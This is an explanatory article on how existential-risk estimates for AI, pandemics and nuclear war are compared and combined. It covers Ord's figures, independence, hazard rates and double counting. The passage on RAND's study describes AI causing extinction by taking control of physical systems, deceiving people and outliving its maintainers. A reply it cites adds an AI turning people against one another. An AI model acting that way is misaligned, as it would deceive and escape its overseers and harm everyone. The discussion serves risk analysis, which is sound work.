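# Comparing and adding existential risks: how nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI count together

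## What question is being asked when existential risks are compared?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation that the survivors never reverse. The standard examples are nuclear war, pandemics of engineered pathogens, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that humans lose control of. Most lists also include extreme climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. A small research field has studied these risks together since the early 2000s, and much of its work involves comparing them.

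Much of the disagreement about how to compare existential risks goes away once three questions are separated. Running them together makes it seem necessary to choose between two readings of a list of such risks. In one reading, AI is now the biggest risk, so nuclear war moves down the list and warrants less worry than it used to. In the other, each new risk adds to the old ones, so nuclear war is as dangerous as ever and the world as a whole is in greater danger.

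To know how large the danger is altogether, we need the total risk, which is the probability that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens in a given period, usually a century. To know which danger is the largest, we need a ranking, which gives only relative position. Where the next million dollars or the next researcher would do the most good depends on the marginal return, which is the risk reduction that the next unit of money or work produces. We can know both the total and the ranking without knowing the marginal return.

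Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity faces a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century and no other danger. Then somebody discovers a second, unrelated danger with a 5% chance. Nuclear war drops from first place to second, but its probability is still 1%, and the total risk rises to nearly 6%. Whether a donor should now switch to the new danger is a separate question. If a million dollars would remove a tenth of the nuclear risk but only a thousandth of the new one, it could lower the nuclear risk by 0.1 percentage points or the new one by 0.005.

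In that example, someone who works on nuclear war would call the other 5% the background risk, meaning all the risk from causes other than the one being considered.

The word "competing" also needs care, because it has two meanings. In everyday speech, two risks compete when they are rivals for the same money or attention. In statistics, risks compete when the first to occur prevents anyone from observing the others, even if work on each risk is funded separately. A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer, and if a pandemic wipes out humanity, humanity cannot later lose control of advanced AI.

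### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field's best-known definition in 2002, under which a risk is existential if the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers mostly keep the idea but vary the wording, and Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that there is still no uniform account of which events qualify.

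A global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. In their 2008 book on the subject, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the minimum severity vague, though they said that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes the passage.

The narrower notion makes risks easier to compare. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that if every existential catastrophe forfeits nearly everything humanity could have achieved, all are about equally bad, and one can compare the risks by probability alone. The entry allows two exceptions. A catastrophe that fills the future with suffering would be far worse than extinction. And a technology such as AI might both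 endanger humanity's potential and help to fulfil it, so a score based only on its contribution to total risk leaves out its possible benefits.

### How the list grew

According to Beard and Torres's history of existential-risk studies, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), scientists did not agree on any mechanism that could kill everyone, short of the universe running down, until the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons came first. Scientists soon dropped an early fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but fallout remained a concern, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

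Environmental dangers followed. Rachel Carson, writing about pesticides in *Silent Spring*, named contamination of the environment "along with" extinction by nuclear war as the central problem of the age, an early case of adding a risk without demoting the previous one. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Their hypothesis helped prompt research on nuclear winter, the idea that nuclear war could also kill through soot from burning cities, which could block sunlight and cause harvests to fail worldwide. By the early 2000s, as Beard and Torres recount, scientists had added biological weapons, nanotechnology, high-energy physics experiments and AI to the list.

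Bostrom's 2002 paper belongs to this last stage. Earlier scientists had mostly worried about one threat each, usually the one closest to their own research. Bostrom grouped the threats by outcome, and without some shared criterion like that, there is little reason to put a virus and a computer program on the same list.

Some entries on the list of existential risks are new dangers, such as the hydrogen bomb, which made the world more dangerous when people invented it. Others, such as asteroids, were dangerous long before people recognized the risk. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. A longer list therefore shows partly that the danger has grown and partly that people know more about it. Ord saw no particular sign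 that new entries were running out. The newer entries haven't replaced nuclear war, which stays on the list for as long as the arsenals exist.

### Ord's table

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the most widely discussed attempt to put numbers on the whole list. It gives his own estimates of the chance that each cause leads to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird (2020) records all of Ord's figures in a database of published estimates.

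| Cause | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
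| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI here means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. "Other human-made risks" is a mixed bag of dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. (The lines sum to about 19%, a little more than one in six, because probabilities do not combine by simple addition.)

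The AI estimate accounts for more than half the total and is a hundred times the nuclear one. Without AI, nuclear war moves from joint fifth to joint fourth, still at 1 in 1,000, and the remaining risks total about 9%. That 9% is the background risk for someone who works on AI. The third line covers risks that nobody has foreseen. Any honest total has to allow for them, but they are hard to use in a ranking because nobody can work directly on an unknown danger.

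Ord broke two of the figures down for Wiblin and colleagues. For AI, he put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives 10%. For nuclear war, he put the chance of a full-scale war at 5% and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%, which gives 0.1%. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is quite likely by the standards of this table, but it ranks low because he expects humanity to recover from one. A ranking of global catastrophic risks, rather than existential ones, would presumably put it much higher.

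### What the figures rest on

Ord warned that his numbers are subjective and that a reader could accept everything else in the book without accepting them. He said they should be the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be three times too high or too low.

Ord's estimate of one in six assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers, above all AI and engineered pandemics, as they become harder to ignore. If people carry on as they are, he guessed the risk would be about one in three. The published figures therefore already include a good deal of future effort, and anyone who stops working on a risk because its estimate is low may be removing part of what made it low.

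The evidence is best for the natural risks at the bottom of the table. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth. Humanity's survival is also evidence that natural risks in general are low, including ones that nobody has discovered yet. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of getting this far would have been about two in a billion. No such record exists for engineered viruses or advanced AI, so the largest estimates, which account for most of the total, have the least evidence behind them.

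That is the main criticism of the table, and *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a programme for testing influential arguments, makes it forcefully. The critics write that the estimates rest on expert intuition, and that studies of political and economic forecasting have found that specialists often do worse than simple rules. They also see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The four could not agree whether shaky probabilities are better than none. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* is friendlier to the project but finds a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. It also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes a dictator's deliberate misuse of an obedient system, or AI that unsettles nuclear strategy.

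The uncertainty affects some comparisons more than others. If the risk from AI is three times lower than Ord estimates and the risk from nuclear war three times higher, the limits of his own margin, the risk from AI is still about eleven times as large. The order of AI and engineered pandemics, however, could easily reverse within that margin.

Other people's estimates differ from Ord's by much more than a factor of three. Although participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks were asked only about extinction, their median estimate of 19% by 2100 was close to Ord's total. But they put superintelligent AI at 5% and nuclear war at 1%, a ratio of five to one, while Ord's ratio is a hundred to one. So two sources can nearly agree on the total and still disagree widely about how much each risk contributes. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put unaligned AI at 0.05% and engineered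 pandemics at 0.0002%. If those two numbers replace Ord's and the rest of his table stays the same, AI falls below nuclear war and the total drops below 6%, nearly all of it from the two vaguest categories. Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe, and he also warned that his figures "should not be taken very seriously". Aird, whose database holds both sets, adds that such estimates are rarely independent, because the people who make them read and talk to one another. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

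None of this addresses the third question. Aird observes that Ord's figures measure the scale of each risk but give little information about how far effort would reduce it (its tractability) or how much work already goes into it. The four critics make the same complaint at greater length. They suspect that biological risk may be more tractable than AI risk, since scientists understand it fairly well and most of the remaining obstacles involve engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If they are right, the next dollar could be better spent on biological risk, even though it is the smaller of Ord's two largest named risks. Their argument rests on general features of the two problems rather than on measurements, and it can't be settled from the table.

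### The 2024 revision

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, with no clear direction overall. He gave no new numbers, saying the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved very far.

Ord gave two reasons for lowering his estimate of the risk from climate change. Emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely. Ord argued that people had lowered the risk itself by keeping emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas the narrower range showed that the risk had already been lower than they feared.

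COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, but it had also shown that researchers could produce several vaccines within a year. On AI, Ord counted the race between large companies as bad and the new interest of governments as good. He saw both good and bad in the shift to language models. The models of the time had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about values and were not inherently agents pursuing goals, but he expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of them.

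The nuclear news was all bad. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord thought arsenals would most likely start to grow again. Such growth bears directly on his 1 in 1,000 estimate, which he had kept so low in 2020 partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with the arsenals of that time to human extinction.

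## How do separate risks add up to a total?

Double counting explains part of the gap between the 19.0% sum of Ord's eleven estimates and his total of one in six, or 16.7%. Take two risks, A and B. Adding their probabilities counts every future in which both catastrophes would happen twice, once under A and once under B, so one of the two copies has to come off:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

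In the earlier example, with a 1% nuclear risk and an unrelated 5% risk, the overlap is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, so the total is 5.95% rather than 6%. Multiplying the two figures to get the overlap assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that if one occurred, the probability of the other would not change.

With a longer list it is tedious to correct for every overlap, and easier to work out the chance of escaping everything. For independent risks, that is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

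total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI, 96.7% for engineered pandemics, 96.7% for unforeseen human-made risks, 98% for other human-made risks, and nearly 100% for each of the remaining seven risks. Multiplying these gives an 82.2% chance of avoiding all of them, which leaves a total risk of 17.8%, or one in 5.6. This rounds to Ord's one in six, while the plain sum would round to one in five. His total is about what independent risks would produce, but his figures are too heavily rounded to show that he assumed independence.

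Rounding also hides the contribution of small risks. Aird's database lists Ord's subtotals as one in six for human-made risks and one in 10,000 for natural ones (excluding pandemics), and the combined total still rounds to one in six.

### When the risks depend on each other

Nobody knows that these risks are independent, and there are good reasons to think some are not. Even so, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk. If that risk is AI, for example, every future with an AI catastrophe already counts towards the total. The total also can't be higher than the sum of the risks, because the sum counts every future with a catastrophe at least once. If the sum exceeds 100%, the upper limit is 100%. For Ord's table, the limits are 10% and 19.0%. The total would be 10% only if all the other catastrophes happened in futures where AI would also have caused one, and 19.0% only if no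 future had more than one catastrophe.

Anything that makes several risks worse at once increases the overlap between them and pulls the total down towards the lower limit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation is much more fragile than it looks. If it is fragile, each of two dangers has a 50% chance of destroying it, and if it isn't, neither can. Each danger then has a 5% probability overall. If the two were independent, the total would be 9.75%, but it is only 7.5% because both depend on civilisation being fragile. One catastrophe can also make another less likely, which pushes the total up towards the plain sum. For example, a nuclear war that set industry back by a century would presumably postpone advanced AI.

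The limits are a quick check on published totals, some of which fall outside them. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, collects predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In September 2023, forecasters there gave AI a 3.39% chance of causing near extinction by 2100, defined as a loss of at least 95% of the human population. The post combines this with the other risks, assuming independence, and gives a total of about 1.9%, which is impossible because the risk from AI alone is higher. For lesser catastrophes, which kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, it gives a total of about 17%, which is also impossible because the listed risks sum to only 12.7%. Multiplying the survival chances gives totals of 3.65% for near extinction and 12.2% for the lesser catastrophes. The author probably updated the individual forecasts but not the totals.

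### Why adding works for small risks

Adding two independent risks double-counts the chance that both happen. That chance is the product of the two risks, so it is much smaller than either when both are small. Two 1% risks have a 0.01% chance of both happening, so their total, the chance of at least one happening, is 1.99%, close to the sum of 2%. Two 50% risks have a 25% chance of both happening, so their total is 75%, while their sum is 100%. Ten independent 1% risks total 9.6%, still close to the sum of 10%, but ten independent 30% risks total 97%, while their sum is a meaningless 300%.

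However, adding even small risks can overstate the total if they are strongly dependent. If two 1% risks would always occur together, their total is 1%, but adding them gives 2%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The categories include fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" here means something far milder than existential. Those 18 probabilities sum to at least 180%, so the sum can't be the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome. If the categories were independent, that chance would be at least 85%. But many of them share causes, such as careless deployment of the same systems, and if a set of 10% risks overlapped completely, the total would be only 10%. Without some idea of how the categories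 depend on each other, we can infer almost nothing about the total from the 18 figures.

### Risk per year

Published estimates cover different periods, and comparing them requires a rate. The usual one is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate stays constant at h per year, the probability of catastrophe within T years is

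1 − e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives too high an answer, for the same reason that adding large risks does: the danger in year 60 matters only if humanity has got through the first 59. Aird's database has several such conversions. An estimate by Simpson from 2016 of 0.2% a year becomes 18.1% a century, where multiplication would give 20%. One by Wells from 2009, of 0.3–0.4% a year, becomes about 29.6% at its midpoint, against 35% by multiplication.

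Converting estimates to the same time period can reverse a comparison. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. That is higher than Ord's one in six for the next century, but 30% spread evenly over five centuries is 6.9% per century, less than half of Ord's figure.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years is a simplification. The danger from the first development of a powerful technology is probably concentrated in a few decades, so the average yearly rate would be wrong for almost every year. The uneven timing doesn't change the total risk for the whole period, which depends only on the hazard summed over all the years. If that sum is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

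Hazard rates also add exactly, even when the risks depend on each other, if each rate is defined by first cause. The hazard from nuclear war is then the chance per year that nuclear war causes the first catastrophe. Only one catastrophe can be the first, so there is no overlap to subtract. If Ord's eleven risks are independent and each is constant over the century, AI contributes 0.105% a year and the whole list 0.197%. Over a hundred years the total accumulates to 0.197, and 1 − e^(−0.197) is 17.8%, the same answer as before.

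### Which catastrophe comes first

Suppose two independent dangers, A and B, have constant hazard rates, and each would have a 50% chance of destroying humanity within some period if it were the only one. The total risk is 75%. In a quarter of cases, neither danger would strike within the period. In another quarter only A would, and in another only B. In the last quarter, either would have destroyed humanity on its own, and by symmetry A strikes first half of the time. A is therefore the cause of destruction in 25% + 12.5% = 37.5% of cases, rather than 50%, and so is B.

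Statisticians call this competing risks. Each danger would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were the only one, but has a 37.5% chance of being the first cause when both are present. Only one danger can be first, so the two 37.5% chances add exactly, to 75%. If the hazard rates are constant but unequal, a danger's chance of being the first cause is the total probability multiplied by its share of the total hazard rate.

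Ord's figures are so small that competition between the risks makes little difference. If his 10% is the probability of an AI catastrophe if there were no other dangers, the chance that AI comes first is about 9.6%, and nuclear war falls from 0.1% to 0.091%. But his 10% could also mean the probability that AI causes the catastrophe in a world that contains all the other dangers. In that case his eleven figures already describe mutually exclusive outcomes, at least if no civilisation can suffer two existential catastrophes, and the total is their sum, 19.0%. The choice between these readings changes the total by about one percentage point, much less than the uncertainty in any of the large entries. For estimates as high as 50%, it would be essential to know which reading the forecaster intended.

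The risks of lesser catastrophes overlap because more than one can happen. A commenter on the Metaculus post points out that a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2030 and an engineered pandemic could do the same in 2060. Both questions could then resolve as "yes", since they are about whether each kind of catastrophe will happen by 2100, not which will happen first.

Even a long record of which cause came first, and when, cannot reveal whether the risks depend on each other. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. He considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death, each with its own potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that cause were the only one. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages, and a researcher sees only that age and the cause. Tsiatis showed that for any pattern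 of ages and causes the researcher records, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly, so a good fit from such a model is no evidence that the causes are independent.

Wrongly assuming that risks are independent can cause a large error. Tsiatis constructed an example with two diseases in which animals that would survive one for a long time tend to die early of the other. In one version, an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 37% chance of living to age 10, in arbitrary units. A statistician who had perfect records of deaths from both diseases but assumed independence would calculate 14%.

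Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which data on explanatory variables overturn the negative result. In medicine, those variables might be age, diet or blood pressure, measured across many patients. Researchers on existential risk can study only one civilisation, which has survived so far. They therefore lack even the record Tsiatis assumed of which cause came first, and any claim about how the risks depend on each other has to rest on arguments about mechanisms.

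Tsiatis's result doesn't change the total, which can be calculated from the first-cause hazards alone. Dependence between the causes matters when estimating what would happen if one of them were removed.

### Do people's estimates add up?

The rules so far apply to probabilities that are consistent with one another, but people's estimates often aren't. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event tends to seem more probable. In one of their experiments, people who estimated the share of American deaths due to natural causes gave an average of 58%. Others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages summed to 73%, even though the three categories together cover the same deaths.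 Listing the categories reminded people of ways of dying that the general phrase did not.

If existential risks worked the same way, a total built from a long list of dangers would be higher than a total people judged directly. Two surveys collected both, and in each the directly judged total was higher.

| Forecast, to 2100 | Parts added | Parts combined as if independent | Total judged directly |
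|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008: extinction | 16.6% | 15.6% | 19% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022: catastrophe | 8.0% | 7.8% | 9.05% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022: extinction | 0.47% | 0.47% | 1% |

The first row uses the medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey of participants at the 2008 conference. Besides the 5% for superintelligent AI, participants gave 5% to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% to all wars, 2% to the single biggest engineered pandemic and smaller figures to a nanotechnology accident, a natural pandemic and nuclear terrorism. The table leaves out their 1% for nuclear wars because "all wars" already includes them. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of unpacking bias, the effect that Tversky and Koehler described. But their list was not meant to be complete. When asked what was missing,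 participants suggested totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and risks from physics research, among others. The extra two or three percentage points in the judged total could be participants' allowance for these.

The other two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the superforecasters' median forecasts for catastrophe were 4% for nuclear weapons,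 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for natural and engineered pathogens together, and 0.05% for natural disasters other than disease. For extinction, AI was highest at 0.38%, followed by nuclear weapons at 0.074%.

Superforecasters' extinction estimates for the listed dangers add up to less than half of their estimate for the total. Unlisted dangers could account for the rest, but they would have to be much deadlier than nuclear war or AI. For the listed dangers, the extinction figures are about 6% of the catastrophe figures. For unlisted dangers to make up the difference in both the catastrophe and extinction totals, between a third and a half of the catastrophes they caused would have to end in extinction. Superforecasters might believe this, but it seems more likely that their estimates are slightly inconsistent.

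Some of the mismatch may come from the use of medians. Imagine three forecasters, each of whom worries about a different danger, gives it 9% and gives the other two dangers nothing. The median for every danger is zero, while the median total is 9%. Medians do add properly if the same people are the pessimists on every question. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger, the institute's research director, said that people's beliefs about different risks were indeed correlated in the tournament, perhaps because they disagree about how fragile the world is in general. That makes the artefact smaller, though it need not remove it. (The correlation is between people's opinions. It does not show that the catastrophes themselves would tend to occur together.)

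Karger also conceded that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A forecaster who has never had to distinguish 0.5% from 1% may answer "1%" to mean "very unlikely, but not impossible". The scoring also gave forecasters little reason to check that their estimates for separate risks were consistent with their estimate of the total. Since no one could wait until 2100 to see who was right, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting how others would answer each question.

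Neither survey is a fair test of support theory, which concerns lists that cover the whole, because both lists left out some categories. Unpacking may well have inflated the individual risks while the missing categories hid the effect. The sum of the parts and the judged total are both imperfect measurements, and a large gap between them is a reason to ask the forecasters what they left out. The gaps in these surveys are smaller than the disagreement between groups. The experts' median total was 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was 1% and 9%. Subtracting the AI specialists' 3% for extinction by AI from the experts' 6% would not give the risk from everything else, because the 6% comes from experts in all the fields.

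The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer set of forecasts, made by a panel in May and June 2026, about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The probability for all other causes depends on how often both kinds of catastrophe occur in the same future. It is 5%, the difference between the two figures, only if they never do. It is 5.6% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 15% if they overlap heavily.

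The institute also asked how much of the total each expert attributed to AI. It avoided the trouble with medians by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. In the slow case, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 2%. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI is becoming hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share regarded the main dangers outside AI as substantial on their own.

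## How should a catastrophe with several causes be counted?

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic destroys civilisation. Someone listing existential risks could reasonably put this catastrophe under AI, because the group would have failed without the AI system, or under engineered pandemics, because a disease did the killing. If one researcher includes it in an estimate of the risk from AI and another includes it in an estimate of the risk from pandemics, adding the two estimates counts it twice.

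Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophes involving AI but no pathogen have a probability of 8%, those involving an engineered pathogen but no AI have 2%, and AI-assisted pandemics have 1%. If only one of these can happen, the total risk is 11%. But if one researcher estimates AI risk, another estimates pandemic risk, and both include AI-assisted pandemics, their estimates are 9% and 3%, which add up to 12%. The formula for independent risks gives 11.7%, which is still too high, because it subtracts only the overlap that two unrelated risks would have, about 0.3%, while the actual overlap is 1%.

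The simplest way to avoid double counting is to list AI-assisted pandemics separately, which Ord's table does not do. At worst, its AI entry could already include all the risk listed under engineered pandemics, which would make the sum of 19.0% too high by 3.3 percentage points. The real overlap is presumably much smaller, because an AI that follows a terrorist's instructions may not count as unaligned.

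### Three ways to file a catastrophe

A list of risks that has no separate entries for combinations of causes needs a rule for where each catastrophe goes. The rule could sort catastrophes by their final mechanism (what kills people), by their initiating cause (what sets events in motion), or by the interventions that would stop them.

| Catastrophe | Final mechanism | Initiating cause | Interventions |
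|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists design a pathogen with AI help | Pandemic | Terrorism, with AI contributing | Safeguards on AI models; disease surveillance |
| AI outside human control releases a pathogen | Pandemic | AI | Research on controlling AI; disease surveillance |
| A false warning from an AI system starts a nuclear war | Nuclear war | AI | Limits on AI in launch decisions; smaller arsenals |

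The final mechanism matters most to people who prepare for disasters, because doctors and vaccine makers face the same disease whoever made it. Counting each catastrophe by its final mechanism is usually easy, but it can leave very little risk counted under AI, because many of the ways AI might kill large numbers of people involve dangers that are already listed separately.

Someone who wants to know how the danger changes as AI improves needs to count catastrophes by their initiating cause instead. That cause is harder to establish, since most causes have earlier causes, and AI may be only one contributor. In that case, its contribution is how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. If the terrorists have a 1.4% chance of success with AI and would have a 1% chance without it, AI accounts for 0.4 percentage points.

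Counting catastrophes by intervention deliberately lists the same catastrophe under every measure that would prevent it. Suppose safeguards on AI models would prevent 60% of AI-assisted pandemics and disease surveillance would prevent 70%. The figures sum to 130% because the two measures overlap, with at least 30% of those pandemics preventable by either one alone. Such a list helps a funder choose between measures, but adding up its figures does not give the total risk.

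### Can AI cause extinction by other means?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of how AI might exterminate humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They set a high bar for extinction because a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the Earth.

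The nuclear route did not meet it. Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team did call geoengineering "a true extinction threat", because industry can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in that case.

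The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the routes: the aim of causing it, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

If we classify catastrophes by their final mechanism, these scenarios all belong under nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the AI category is left mostly with scenarios the RAND team did not examine. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these risks, mainly objects that an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry. It could turn some people against others, and would have billions of years to kill everyone. The RAND team gave no probability for extinction, and their findings are even less informative about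 a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

Vermeer's advice fits the intervention rule. In his Scientific American article, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would reduce the danger "whether from AI or some other cause". A funder can pay for surveillance without first deciding which category of risk an AI-assisted pandemic belongs to.

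### How much does AI add to biological risk?

To classify a catastrophe by its initiating cause, we need to know how much difference AI makes. The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

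That looks like no effect, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. (Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.)

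Suppose, for illustration, that novices without AI posed a 1% risk of catastrophe and that the same ratio applied. With AI the risk would be between 0.74% and 2.62%, so AI could reduce the risk slightly or increase it by up to 1.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is wider, because the trial tested novices rather than experts and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles in real life. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly as models and people's skill in using them improve.

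Models have improved a good deal since then. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety assessment, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic tested the model against two thresholds. The lower one is significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 reaches it, but treats the model as if it does. The higher one is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of this, though much less clearly than earlier models did, and that it could probably speed up such a team and improve its chances. It described the resulting catastrophic risk as low, but higher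 than for any previous model and with "significant uncertainty".

These conclusions are compatible with the trial, because they concern other users, a newer model and a different kind of test. Hong and colleagues measured what novices managed to do in a laboratory. Anthropic relied on computer-based tests and on experts' ratings of what people produced with the model's help. Its trial of catastrophic biological scenarios had only five teams of three people. An outside assessment of the next version, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But the reviewers object that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no third-party check of it.

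None of this evidence measures how much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. A forecaster can still estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic from all causes, and add it to the total, without deciding how much of it is due to AI.

### Risk factors and chains of catastrophes

A conflict between great powers could raise existential risk even if it did not itself destroy humanity, because it might push governments to rush AI development, restart biological weapons programmes or put nuclear forces on higher alert. A condition that raises several risks in this way is called a risk factor.

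We can measure how much great-power conflict adds to existential risk by comparing the total risk with and without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a conflict this century, and that the total risk is 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 14%. If the conflict really causes the extra danger, preventing it would lower the overall risk to 10%, so it is responsible for four percentage points. The estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war already include those points, so adding a separate 4% for great-power conflict would count them twice.

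Assessing dangers separately can also make the total too low. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) describe a future in which people cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles have to be replenished, so if a war or a pandemic wrecks the society spraying them, temperatures rise rapidly towards where they would have been without the spraying. The heat then hits a population already weakened by the first disaster.

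Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that such a spraying scheme is running, a 10% chance that some otherwise survivable disaster then stops it, and a 5% chance that humanity never recovers from the combination. Multiplying these gives 0.15%, higher than Ord's estimate for either nuclear war or climate change. A researcher who studied only the disaster would call it survivable, and one who studied only the climate might assume that the spraying continues, so the combined risk would be missing from both estimates.

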